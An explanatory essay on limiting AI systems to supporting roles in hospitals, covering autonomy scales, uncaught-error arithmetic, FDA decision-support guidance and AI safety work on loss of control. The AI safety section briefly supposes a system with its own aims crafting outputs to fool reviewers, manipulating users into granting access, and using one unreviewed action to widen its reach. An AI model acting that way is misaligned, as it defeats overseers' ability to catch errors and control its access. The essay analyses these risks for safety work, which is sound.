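# Limiting AI Systems to Supporting Roles as a Way to Control Risk

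## What limiting an AI system to a supporting role means

Organisations that adopt artificial intelligence (AI) often try to keep it safe by giving it a subordinate job. The system drafts, summarises, flags or suggests, and a person decides what to do with the result. Hospitals do this with software that writes clinical notes or warns that a patient may be getting worse, and software firms do it with coding tools that must ask before running a command. Regulators also rely on the idea. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, grades the risk of some AI models partly by how much weight their output carries in a decision. The reasoning is that a mistake in a draft harms nobody until someone acts on it, so a competent person who reviews the draft first should catch most of the mistakes that could do damage.

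That idea is hard to test without knowing what the limit consists of. "It only drafts" can mean that a contract restricts the system to drafting, or that the software can only write to a text box.

### Four ways to confine an assistant

Suppose a hospital deploys an assistant to draft notes of outpatient consultations from transcripts. The doctor corrects each draft and puts it in the patient's record. The assistant runs on a large language model, a type of AI system trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. The model can do much more than draft notes. It will answer a doctor's question about a dose, and with a login to the hospital's ordering system it could order a blood test. The hospital doesn't want it to do either, and has four ways to prevent this.

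Limiting an AI system to a supporting role can mean stating its purpose. For example, a hospital's contract and training slides might describe an AI assistant as a tool for drafting consultation notes. Staff then know what the hospital bought it for, and the wording may matter later if a patient is harmed and lawyers ask who is responsible. But the description doesn't prevent other uses, so a doctor who types in a dosing question still gets an answer.

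A clinic can forbid staff to ask the AI system about diagnosis or treatment, or to sign its drafts without reading them. Unlike a statement of the system's purpose, a rule can be enforced through discipline. But it works only while staff know it and choose to follow it, and a doctor running forty minutes late may ignore it.

One way to limit an AI system to a supporting role is to require a person's approval. For example, a medical record system can hold each draft in a pending tray until a doctor presses a button to sign it. The software enforces this step, so nobody can forget it, but it cannot make the doctor read the draft. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, list this arrangement as a design tactic called "write staging", in which the system writes only to drafts or pending records that a person can amend before submission.

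Another way to limit the assistant is to withhold access, so that it has no login for the ordering system and can write only to the pending tray. Neither a doctor's request nor an error in the model can then make it order a blood test unless an administrator changes the settings. The assistant can still influence treatment through its drafts, because a draft can suggest doubling a dose and a reader can act on the suggestion.

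Most hospitals would presumably combine several of these limits. Talking about them as if they were one limit can hide differences in risk. Two hospitals can describe the same assistant in the same words but face very different risks, because one has withheld the logins and the other has only written slides describing its role.

### Autonomy, capability, permission and task

Several properties of a system get mixed up in talk about limits, and one can change while the others stay put.

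*Autonomy* is how far a system acts without a person deciding or approving each step. An assistant that files its notes overnight without review has much more autonomy than it would if it had to wait for a signature. *Capability* is what a system is able to do, whether or not anyone allows it to. The hospital's assistant is able to answer dosing questions from the day it arrives, whatever policy the hospital sets.

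*Permission* is what a system can technically reach or do in a given deployment: its tools, logins and rights to write. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls nearly the same thing "action space", and Safin and Balta prefer "agency". Some authors use "permission" more broadly. In *ARC* (2026), a governance scheme for robots and other autonomous machines, permission also depends on regulation, on the people the machine serves and on the oversight around it. A robot fit to run by itself in a warehouse therefore has no permission to do so in a care home. That wider sense is closer to "authorisation". The narrow sense is more useful for finding out what a limit physically prevents, since a system can still have the login for something it isn't authorised to do.

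A *supporting role* is one in which the system informs, drafts or suggests, and a person both makes the decision and carries it out. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reproduces a four-step scale from the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, whose two lowest steps differ in who carries out the action. On the lowest step, the system recommends and only a human decides whether to act. On the next, the system proposes an action and performs it once a human approves. If the hospital's assistant drafts a referral letter and the doctor sends it, the assistant is in a supporting role. If the assistant sends the letter itself when the doctor clicks "approve", it has strictly speaking left that role, though many people would say that both arrangements keep a human in charge.

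A *narrow task* is one with a small, fixed set of inputs and outputs, however autonomously the system performs it. For example, a program that estimates kidney function from each new blood result and posts the figure to the chart performs a narrow task with full autonomy. The scales that Lassiter and Bent collected treat breadth of task separately from autonomy. One of them, by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, runs from mastery of a single specialty, such as one game, to the whole range of human cognitive work, and does not cover who supervises the system.

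In practice, an AI system's autonomy and its permissions can vary independently. Safin and Balta describe a "supertool" that can update a database or dispatch a formal notification, but only when a human operator triggers each step, so it has wide permissions and little autonomy. They contrast it with a monitor that scans new legislation around the clock and posts briefings to an internal dashboard, with read-only access to its outside sources. The monitor has high autonomy but very little power to change anything.

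A single score for "level of AI" could not show which of the two is safer. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) instead rates a system from one to three on twelve separate dimensions, including autonomy, authority to act, reach into other systems and reversibility. A three on any dimension puts the whole system in the top risk tier. The supertool would be in that tier because of its irreversible actions, even though a person starts every one of them. The scoring thus assumes that human approval does not offset the risk of what a system can do. Liu and colleagues support this judgement with an appeal to caution and a worked illustration, but no data on accidents.

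### Scales of autonomy

Attempts to measure autonomy in steps go back to work on remote-controlled submersibles. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out ten levels of automation. At the lowest level, the human does everything. At three successive middle levels, the computer suggests one course of action, carries it out if the human approves, or carries it out unless the human vetoes it in time. At the highest level, the computer acts and decides whether to tell anyone.

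A single scale of automation is too coarse, because a machine can do nearly all of one part of a job and none of another. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits the work into four stages that can each have their own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. The hospital's assistant gathers and condenses almost everything that goes into the note, but under a strict supporting role it neither decides nor acts. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. In the hospital, for example, a doctor who reads the assistant's summary is doing a different job from one who writes the summary.

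Most recent work on AI agents builds on the autonomy scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). An agent here is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Feng and colleagues define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers design it to operate without user involvement, and they name each of five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, and observer. To show that autonomy can vary while the model, tools, and request stay the same, they follow one agent through all five levels as it handles a request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

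The same exercise applies to the hospital's assistant if we assume for now that it is allowed to read the record, write and file notes, send referral letters and book tests. A patient has had a cough for two months, and the doctor wants the assistant to write up the visit and arrange the follow-up.

When the doctor is the **operator** (level 1), she plans the work and asks the assistant to help with parts of it. She might request a summary of earlier visits or accept a suggested phrase. The assistant may offer help unprompted, but it acts only with her approval and leaves matters of judgement to her, such as whether the patient's remark about drinking belongs in the note. Feng and colleagues think this level suits high-stakes expert work, where an inaccurate action has serious consequences and someone has to be accountable.

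As a **collaborator** (level 2), she shares the work with the assistant, which compiles the history and the medication list while she writes the assessment in the same document. She can rewrite its part or take over at any point. This level depends on each being able to hand work to the other and on a shared view of what each has done.

At level 3 the assistant leads and the doctor becomes its **consultant**. It plans the note and the follow-up, then asks her whether she suspects the blood-pressure tablets and whether she wants an X-ray before the referral. She answers and asks for changes, but she may be unable to edit the text directly or take over. Her knowledge still shapes the result, provided the assistant asks the right questions at the right time.

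As **approver** (level 4) she sees much less. The assistant writes the note and the letter, picks the clinic, and stops only when it cannot continue or when an action is consequential enough to need her approval. She may have set those conditions beforehand, for instance that no letter is sent without her consent. A consultant (level 3) would help decide what the letter should ask the specialist, but an approver is only asked to approve the finished letter. Feng and colleagues worry that disengaged users may approve without looking and that the agent may fail to recognise which actions are consequential.

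At level 5 the doctor is an **observer**. The assistant files the note, sends the letter and books the X-ray. She can only read the log or use an emergency off switch. An interviewee in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), a study of AI agents in healthcare, feared this arrangement even for paperwork, saying that putting patient histories into permanent records with no human oversight would lead to "terrible mistakes" over enough patients. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) uses a shorter, three-level scale for medical agents. At the lowest level, the agent pre-fills report templates and a clinician confirms every decision. No system had fully reached the highest level by the middle of 2026.

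The assistant the hospital actually bought, which drafts a whole note and waits for a signature, doesn't fit neatly into any one level of the scale. The doctor calls it up, as an operator would, and can edit freely, like a collaborator. But the draft arrives complete and needs one click, which puts her in the approver's position. Because the scale is based on the software's design, the level is the same whether a doctor reworks each note or signs it unread.

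### Autonomy as a choice

Feng and colleagues argue that developers choose how much autonomy an AI system has, whereas older scales tended to treat autonomy as rising with ability. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has low autonomy, while a mediocre one can run unsupervised on a simple, well-defined job. Autonomy also does not depend on the range of an agent's tools. In another of their examples, an agent that can call only a calculator works through sums in the background all day without supervision.

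If Feng and colleagues are right that autonomy can be set separately from capability, a hospital does not have to accept more autonomy each time the model improves. The strategy of supporting roles depends on this. However, their proposed way of measuring autonomy does not fully separate the two. They would run an agent on a task with no help, then add user involvement until it succeeds. An agent can fail the solo run because it is designed to wait for a user or because it isn't capable enough, and the procedure gives a similar result in both cases. They also concede that adjacent levels of autonomy may differ little in danger. An agent that can do something harmful after one easy approval poses much the same risk as one that needs no approval.

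Safin and Balta accept that autonomy and reach are distinct but argue that a deployer cannot set them independently. The more freely a system runs, the fewer chances a person has to correct it, so its reach must be limited to what it can handle reliably by itself. They also argue that whether an action can be reversed depends on the action, not on whether a person approved it. For example, a filed note already sent to the patient's insurer is just as hard to recall whether or not a doctor signed it.

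A framework from ExxonMobil gives a procedure for separating what an AI system can do from what it is allowed to do. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) compare AI systems with employees, who may be able to do a task alone but still need a manager's approval. Reviewers first grade a system's capability from C1, a model that returns a result when called, to C5, a system able to run an entire operation. That grade limits the autonomy they can allow. Within that limit, they choose a level from A1 to A5 based on the possible damage, whether anyone can undo it and who would be accountable. At A2 the system gives advice and humans carry everything out, while at A3 it acts under supervision, so a supporting role extends only to A2. If the risk is too high even at A1, the company should not deploy the system as it stands.

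Zheng and colleagues describe two systems in use, each run one level below the highest its capabilities would allow. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could pursue that goal by itself (C4), but it runs at A3 because an unsupervised repair can corrupt data that other systems depend on. The other helps engineers work through about 20,000 field reports a year. It can plan and use tools (C3), but the company allows it only to advise (A2) because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is installed in a well.

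The case for A2 is that a failure produces a flawed recommendation, which a human reviewer can catch. But the reviewer may miss it, and according to the framework's own table, advice at A2 may indirectly degrade human decisions. Zheng and colleagues leave evaluation across applications to future work, so the two cases show how a company sets a limit but provide little evidence of how well it holds. The limit is also easy to move, because the company can shift a system from A2 to A3 as confidence grows, without reassessing the system's capability.

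### Intended use and actual use

The *intended use* of a product is the purpose its maker states in the labelling, instructions and advertising. The term in British and EU law is "intended purpose", and its wording can matter a great deal. *Actual use* is what people do with the product. The hospital's assistant is intended for drafting notes, but its actual use is whatever people in the clinic do with it.

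The gap between them takes several forms. *Repurposing* happens when users give a system a task it was not deployed for, such as when a doctor asks the note-drafting assistant what might explain the cough. A *workaround* is an informal way of getting the work done that avoids a step the system requires. For example, a clinic might let the drafts pile up and have one doctor sign them all on Friday. *Shadow use* is using an AI tool at work that the organisation has not approved, as when a doctor who finds the official assistant too restricted pastes the transcript into a chatbot on her own phone. Of the hospital's four limits, only the staff rule might apply to her.

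*Role creep* is slower. It is the gradual widening of a system's role after deployment, without a fresh assessment of risk. The assistant starts by drafting notes, one update adds suggested billing codes, another adds suggested tests, and nobody ever decides that it should advise on care. Some of the frameworks guard against this. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that fix the highest level at which an agent may operate and that lapse when the agent's tools or setting change. Liu and colleagues tell users to reassess a system after any change in its capabilities, tools or context. Both rules should apply when an update adds suggested tests, but they may not apply when the doctors in a department stop correcting the drafts over the course of a year, because the software and the setting are the same as on the first day.

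## The argument that a supporting role contains risk

The case for a supporting role depends on a person reviewing each draft before anyone acts on it. Nobody at the hospital has to understand why the model makes mistakes, or predict which ones it will make, as long as every mistake reaches someone who can recognise it.

Written out in full, the argument has six premises:

- **Premise A:** The stated role matches what the product does.
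- **Premise B:** Users keep to that role.
- **Premise C:** The role stays the same over time.
- **Premise D:** The person between the system and the outcome catches errors before they do harm.
- **Premise E:** The system cannot act beyond what the organisation has granted it.
- **Premise F:** The limit is worth its cost, so the organisation keeps it.

If all six are true, the system can do harm only through errors the reviewer doesn't catch, and the hospital can estimate how many there will be before deploying it.

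All six assumptions look reasonable in the clinic. The maker built and tested the assistant for drafting notes, so the contract describes it correctly. Doctors answer for what they sign, which gives them a reason to follow the rules. The software gains no new tasks unless somebody installs an update. The doctor was in the room, so she knows whether the patient said 5 milligrams or 50. The assistant has no login, so it cannot order anything. And if correcting a draft takes less time than typing a note, nobody will have much reason to end the arrangement soon.

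The argument can support a modest conclusion or an ambitious one, and the two are easy to confuse. The modest conclusion is that a model does less harm with a reviewer than without one. This is true if the reviewer catches any errors, provided the hospital would have used the model in the same way without a reviewer. The ambitious conclusion is that the remaining harm is small enough to accept, even in a clinic where a wrong dose can kill. Whether this is true depends on how many errors remain after review.

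### The arithmetic of uncaught errors

A short formula gives the number of errors that get through:

uncaught errors = outputs × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

The catch rate is the share of the system's harmful errors that the reviewer stops. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant writes 1,000 drafts and 2% of them, or 20, contain a harmful error. Doctors who catch 90% of these errors let 2 through, while doctors who catch only 20% let 16 through, not much better than the 20 that would get through without review. The model and the job description are identical in both cases, so the ambitious conclusion depends heavily on catch rates measured in real use.

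Only harmful errors should count. If a batch of drafts contained 18 misspellings and 2 wrong doses, a doctor who corrected every misspelling but missed both doses would catch 90% of the errors without preventing any harm.

Because the terms multiply, a loss in one can cancel a gain in another. Suppose a new model halves the error rate to 1%, and doctors who now see fewer mistakes relax until they catch only 80% of them. Two errors still get through per 1,000 drafts. If doctors relax until they catch only 70%, three errors get through, and the clinic is less safe than it was with the old model. If the assistant makes notes so easy to produce that the clinic writes twice as many, uncaught errors also double, provided the error and catch rates stay the same.

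This assumes that doctors use the assistant only for notes. Suppose instead that 5% of its 1,000 outputs are answers to questions about diagnosis or treatment, that 20% of those answers are wrong, and that doctors catch half of the wrong ones. Doctors would then miss 1.9 of the 19 errors in the 950 notes and 5 of the 10 errors in the 50 answers. The answers would make up one-twentieth of the outputs but nearly three-quarters of the uncaught errors.

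There are reasons to expect worse rates outside the role. The maker tested the assistant on notes, and perhaps nobody tested it on dosing questions. A doctor can check a note against her memory of the visit, but she probably asks a dosing question because she doesn't know the answer.

Still, the result depends on how risky each stray use is. With these figures, an answer is 50 times as likely as a note to contain an uncaught error (10% versus 0.2%), and stray use causes most of the uncaught errors once it exceeds about 2% of all use. But a strong general model may answer dosing questions as accurately as it drafts notes. If only 2% of the answers were wrong and doctors still caught half of the errors, the 50 answers would leave 0.5 uncaught errors, compared with 1.9 from the notes.

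A hospital could easily overlook that doctors were asking the system questions outside its assigned role. An audit that compared signed notes with recordings of the visits could find the 1.9 errors in the notes but none of the 5 in the answers to doctors' questions, because it would not include those answers.

### The FDA's two axes

In August 2026, the FDA applied similar reasoning to medical software in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Generative AI models produce new content such as text or images, and US law can treat software built on them as a medical device if it has a medical purpose.

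The FDA proposes to judge the risk of each function of such software on two axes. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes both. The activity axis has four steps: non-directive output, output that directs an action, action under a health professional's supervision, and full autonomy. The other axis runs from limited to severe consequences of relying on a wrong output. A score for the risk of a future heart attack is non-directive, while telling a patient to seek emergency care directs an action. This contrast is adapted from *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter.

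Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, gives more of the FDA's examples in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low, while advice on whether chest pain needs an emergency department visit, or on how to adjust an insulin dose, ranks high. Among autonomous actions, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

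A system on the lowest two steps of the activity axis is in a supporting role, because a person still decides and acts. Yet insulin advice ranks high on the FDA's chart, so under this scheme confining a system to advice is not enough to make it low-risk.

Lenz compares the chart with ISO 14971, a standard for managing the risks of medical devices, in which risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. As software moves towards full autonomy, oversight falls and a wrong output becomes more likely to cause harm. In the arithmetic, the activity axis stands in for the share of errors that nobody catches. The consequence axis adds how bad each error is, which a simple count leaves out. But like the autonomy levels of Feng and colleagues, the activity axis doesn't measure how carefully anyone reads the output, so it is only a rough substitute for a catch rate.

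FDA staff suggest that directiveness may be a continuum, and they raise the case of a conversation that starts with general information and becomes more directive with each turn. In their view, adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction does not make it less directive. Arnold & Porter also report that the FDA is considering whether software for patients is riskier than software for clinicians, since patients may be less able to judge an answer. The agency raises a similar question about generalists who use a tool in place of specialists.

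The discussion paper also bears on the first three premises. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that the risks the FDA identifies include uncertainty about the limits of a device's intended use and declining performance over the device's life. The agency also doubts that companies can test a representative sample of possible user inputs and software responses. Its proposed tests would therefore check, according to Innolitics, whether a system stays within its scope when a user pushes it or a long conversation drifts. A system would also fail if it refused too often.

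After release, clinicians might review samples of real outputs, and companies might periodically repeat the original tests. The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for such monitoring. This would give regulators evidence about real use that laboratory tests cannot fully supply, but it would reveal some failures of premises B and C only after patients had been exposed to them.

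The FDA describes the paper as material for discussion, not draft or final guidance, and leaves open whether the agency has the legal authority to adopt the approaches in it. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), another law firm's analysis, notes that the FDA has not said how much scrutiny devices in each region of the chart would receive, or how the chart relates to the three existing risk classes for devices. Formal guidance could take years, since key guidance came several years after the FDA's first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019.

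The paper drew more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation whose members include device makers and model developers, supported the two axes and agreed with the FDA about disclaimers. But it objected that companies and reviewers have no consistent way to place a product on either axis, and it asked for objective criteria with worked examples. It also warned against abrupt lines between categories, because if a small difference in description brings a much heavier regulatory burden, companies may design around the line and neglect the risk.

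The Chamber's members have an interest in lighter rules, but this warning raises a serious problem for premise A. A company that faces a lighter burden for "informing" than for "directing" has a reason to describe its product as informing.

The Chamber also disputed the presumption that tools for patients are riskier. It wanted the FDA to consider the whole path from output to clinical action, including how urgent the situation is and whether a qualified person reviews the output. Information for discussion at a future appointment would then count as less risky than a recommendation to change a medicine immediately. The chart would match the arithmetic more closely, since the reviewer's qualifications affect the catch rate, but even a qualified reviewer may miss errors.

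Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because the groups think the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. Evaluating a product is different from checking one draft, so this position is compatible with premise D. However, a hospital that treats its doctors as the main safeguard should notice that provider groups don't want doctors to carry the responsibility alone.

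### The version from AI safety

AI safety researchers make a related argument about systems that may be much more capable than a note-drafting assistant, and less trustworthy. They worry about losing control, meaning that people can no longer effectively direct or stop a system. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, distinguish three degrees of loss of control by how severe and persistent the harm is. A "deviation" causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, as in human extinction.

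Researchers don't yet understand well which of a model's capabilities and tendencies lead to such events. Stix and colleagues therefore propose limiting three things outside the model: its deployment context, its affordances and its permissions. The *deployment context* is the system's intended use and the environment it runs in. *Affordances* are the resources and opportunities through which it can affect the world, and *permissions* are its authorisations to use them. In the hospital, a connection to the ordering system would be an affordance, and the right to use it to read test results but not to order tests would be a permission. When software enforces the affordances and permissions, they determine what the system can technically reach or do.

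To apply this framework to the assistant, the hospital would first ask whether the clinic is a high-stakes setting and whether an error could spread to connected systems, for example from a note to the pharmacy's records. For each affordance, the hospital would ask whether drafting notes requires it and consider every action the affordance could make possible, including those nobody has in mind. It would then cut permissions to the minimum that drafting requires, a rule known in computer security as least privilege. Before expanding permissions again, it would weigh the benefits against the loss of oversight.

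This version of the argument depends mostly on premise E, whereas the hospital's usual reasoning depends on premise D. The difference matters if a system's errors are deliberate. The arithmetic is based on accidental errors, which a reviewer has a steady chance of noticing. A system with aims of its own might produce outputs designed to look right to the reviewer, who could then miss nearly all of the most dangerous ones. Withholding a login blocks a deliberate attempt as well as it blocks an accidental one. However, Stix and colleagues warn that a future system might manipulate a poorly informed user into granting it more access.

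Stix and colleagues do not expect such limits to be enough. They argue that economic and strategic pressure will push organisations to use AI in more high-stakes settings with broader access. Unless people manage this carefully, they think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which a malfunction or a system with the wrong goals could cause loss of control. They consider it highly unlikely that society would avoid such a threat indefinitely. They want limits on access combined with emergency plans, testing and close monitoring. Their forecast rests on a theoretical model and includes no estimate of probability, but even these advocates of limiting access foresee strong pressure against premise F.

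In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues argue that developers should stop short of full autonomy and keep some human control in place. They rank systems by how much control the user hands over, from a model whose output has no effect on how a program runs to an agent that writes and executes new code by itself. They assess how each level affects values such as safety, privacy and accuracy, and conclude that the risks to people grow as users give up more control.

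One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when US warning computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Officers discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems. The example supports human oversight, but it also shows that premise D requires a second source of information. A doctor who reviews a note from her own consultation can check it against her memory of the visit, but she has no such memory to rely on when she signs a week of colleagues' notes.

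Mitchell and colleagues argue against fully autonomous systems, which doesn't establish that the least autonomous ones are safe. If risk rises with the control that users cede, a supporting role is safer than full autonomy for the same model and the same use. That leaves open how many errors a reviewer misses, and whether people use a low-autonomy system for the purpose its developers intended.

### When one premise fails

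Any one of the six premises can fail while the other five hold. The clinic is a convenient baseline for comparing the results. It has 1,000 drafts, a 2% error rate and a 90% catch rate, which leaves 2 uncaught errors.

Premise A fails if the description of the role is wrong from the start. Suppose the contract describes the assistant as a drafting tool, but every note it writes ends with a treatment plan that the doctor never mentioned. All the doctors follow the rules, but they still receive treatment advice. If this advice had the same error and catch rates as the stray answers (20% wrong, half caught), 1,000 outputs would leave 100 uncaught errors. The hospital's estimate of 2 would have been correct if the assistant had only drafted notes.

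Premise B fails when the description is right but users stray from it. In the earlier example, this raised the number of uncaught errors from 2 to 6.9. Telling doctors to read their notes more carefully would help little, since even a perfect check would remove only 1.9 of those errors. The hospital would gain more by blocking treatment questions, or by testing the assistant on them and giving doctors a way to verify the answers.

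Role creep is a failure of premise C in which an initially accurate assessment goes out of date. At the same rates, every percentage point of output that shifts from notes to advice adds about one uncaught error per 1,000. If the share of advice grew by one point a month, the clinic's uncaught errors would rise from 2 per 1,000 to nearly 14 per 1,000 in a year. The assessment on file would still list 2, and no monthly increase would be large enough to prompt a review.

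If reviewers stop catching errors (premise D), the total rises towards 20, the total with no review. The clinic might even be worse off than if it had openly abolished the review, because managers who believe that somebody is checking have less reason to add other safeguards or to keep the assistant away from cases where a mistake would be dangerous.

A failure of premise E may hardly change the number of errors. Suppose a badly configured login lets the assistant turn 1% of its outputs into orders that nobody reviews. Ten such orders with a 2% error rate contain 0.2 errors on average. But nobody can stop a wrong order before it takes effect, and some orders cannot be undone, so the severity of errors matters much more here than their number. A system with aims of its own could also use a single unreviewed action to gain further access, after which the original limits might no longer hold.

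Premise F depends on how much time the review takes. If a doctor spends two minutes on each draft, 1,000 drafts take about 33 hours and she stops 18 errors, which is a little under two hours of review for each one. If a new model makes harmful errors in only 0.2% of drafts, the same 33 hours stop 1.8 errors, at more than 18 hours each, so the case for ending the review gets stronger as the model improves. The same kind of pressure is central to a long-running debate in AI safety about whether people will settle for tools that advise when agents that act are more useful. Lifting the limit isn't always a mistake, because the new model without review would leave 2 uncaught errors per 1,000 drafts, as many as the old model left with a careful reviewer. But if the hospital ended the review to save money while still using the old model, 20 errors per 1,000 drafts would get through.

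## Limits set by the stated purpose of a product

Limiting an AI system to a supporting role to control risk assumes that the system's stated role matches what the product does. A hospital usually gets its description of that role from the company that sells the software, which writes it with the law in mind. Regulators decide which duties apply to a product largely based on what its maker intends it for. A few sentences on a website can therefore determine whether anyone outside the company examines the software before doctors use it.

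There are good reasons to regulate software in a supporting role more lightly. Much hospital software does little damage when it fails, and reviewing all of it as strictly as a pacemaker would be slow and expensive. In the US, software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a medical device can be sold without FDA permission. In Great Britain, an outside body must certify medical devices in class IIa and above, but products that aren't devices need no such certificate. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a decision.

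Under all three regimes, as under the FDA's proposed chart, companies benefit from describing their products modestly. Suppose the maker of the hospital's drafting assistant wants to add treatment suggestions and learns that they would make the assistant a medical device. The company can drop the suggestions, which narrows the product, or keep them and call them "documentation prompts". Only the first choice makes patients safer, but both save the company the cost of certification if nobody compares the description with the software.

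### The American exemption for decision support

Clinical decision support is software that gives health professionals alerts, scores or recommendations about a patient. In 2016 Congress took some of it out of the definition of a medical device, through a law called the 21st Century Cures Act. The FDA explains how it reads that exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document. Software qualifies only if it meets all four of these criteria:

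1. The maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns and signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. The maker intends it to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. The maker intends it to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
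4. The maker intends it to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, and does not intend her to rely primarily on them when she diagnoses or treats a patient.

Suppose the hospital's assistant had a new panel showing treatment options for the patient with the two-month cough. The panel could use the radiologist's written report on the chest X-ray, but it would fail criterion 1 if it analysed the X-ray itself. It could show the doctor a list of options, even a ranked one. If it sent the same list to the patient, it would fail criterion 3, because a patient is not a health professional.

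Criterion 4 comes closest to defining a supporting role. It describes the reviewer premise D depends on, a person who can see why the software recommends something and who makes up her own mind. The FDA recommends that makers tell her what the software is for, which inputs it needs, and how they developed and tested it. They should also tell her which patients the test data came from, so that she can judge whether her own patient resembles them. The output should show what is missing or unusual in the case at hand, such as a record with no smoking history.

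Reading all this takes time, so the FDA does not accept that software for urgent decisions can meet criterion 4. An alarm for sepsis or stroke counts as a device even though a clinician decides how to respond. The agency reasons that people in a hurry rely too much on automated suggestions. The law firm Cooley points out in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) that the FDA supports this claim with a single 2004 article from an aeronautics institute.

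### The January 2026 guidance

The FDA revised its guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. The four criteria come from the statute and stayed the same, but the agency changed how it treats software that gives only one answer.

Under the FDA's previous guidance, from 2022, software failed criterion 3 if it gave a doctor one specific recommendation or a risk score for a particular disease. Companies had to offer a list of options instead. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) describes a problem with this requirement, which seemed to apply even when only one option made clinical sense. Padding the list with treatments that no doctor would choose gives doctors more to read and does not work as a safeguard.

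The FDA still holds that a single specific recommendation fails criterion 3. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules, a policy known as enforcement discretion. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) observe in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that developers get the same result as they would from a wider exemption, but the FDA can still decide to enforce the rules later. They also find it unusual that the agency made changes of this size without asking for public comment.

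The examples in the guidance come in pairs, one tolerated and one regulated:

- Software may recommend a specific antibiotic on the basis of symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. If it also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, it is a device.
- Software may estimate a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If it predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it is a device.
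- Software may assign a patient with chronic low back pain to one course of care, such as referral to a spine surgeon. If it does so for acute pain after an accident, where treatment may be urgent, it is a device.

At a public briefing in March, recorded in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official explained that a recommendation about harm within 24 hours does not always fail criterion 4. The deciding factor is whether the clinician has enough time to consider the basis for the advice.

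A harder problem is who decides that only one option is appropriate. Covington notes that the FDA has not told developers how to judge this. One of the agency's examples is software that suggests a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. The software may present a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". In practice, the software would often have to make that judgement for each patient. If it attributes the man's cough to his blood-pressure tablets, it might drop lung cancer from the list as too unlikely. The doctor can still think of cancer unprompted, but if the software is wrong, she has lost the reminder that would have helped her notice the mistake.

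Gonzalez and Newberger think the FDA had been too cautious about some low-risk software. But they ask whether the agency has now put innovation ahead of patient safety to some extent, since risk scores and likely diagnoses can endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them.

The guidance also leaves much about AI unresolved. The FDA mentions AI only as one of several techniques a developer might describe to users. According to Covington, the agency does not directly address how AI products could meet the criteria or how it will treat chatbots for clinicians. At the March briefing, an official said that software built on a large language model may meet criterion 4 if it sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis for its recommendations. This condition is demanding because a model can write plausible reasons for a wrong answer, and a doctor may find them convincing without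 checking them against a guideline or the patient's record.

### Intended reliance and actual reliance

Under Criterion 4, the maker must intend doctors to be able to review the basis for the software's recommendation, and must not intend them to rely primarily on that recommendation. The criterion doesn't cover how doctors actually use the software, which has to be measured separately.

Suppose two hospitals install the same exempt software. Doctors at the first open the explanation behind 80% of its recommendations. Doctors at the second, who each see twice as many patients, open 5%. The software has the same legal status at both hospitals, and its label accurately describes what the maker intended. But the doctors at the second hospital are probably relying on the recommendations in most cases.

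A hospital could measure reliance more directly by collecting cases in which the software was wrong and counting how often doctors followed it. If they followed 70 of 100 harmful recommendations, the catch rate would be 30%, regardless of the purpose stated on the label. The hospital would learn much less from how often doctors agreed with correct recommendations, because doctors who think independently and those who click "accept" without reading will both agree with most of them.

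The FDA comes nearest to asking for evidence of this kind when it mentions usability tests, in which a developer watches people use a product. It writes that developers may need such tests "in some cases" to determine whether a product meets criterion 4. An official who was asked at the March briefing what evidence would be suitable said that the FDA has no specific recommendations but may request information if it doubts that a product qualifies. A good usability test would at least show whether doctors can review the basis for a recommendation, but it would be weaker evidence of how often they do so in everyday practice, when nobody is watching.

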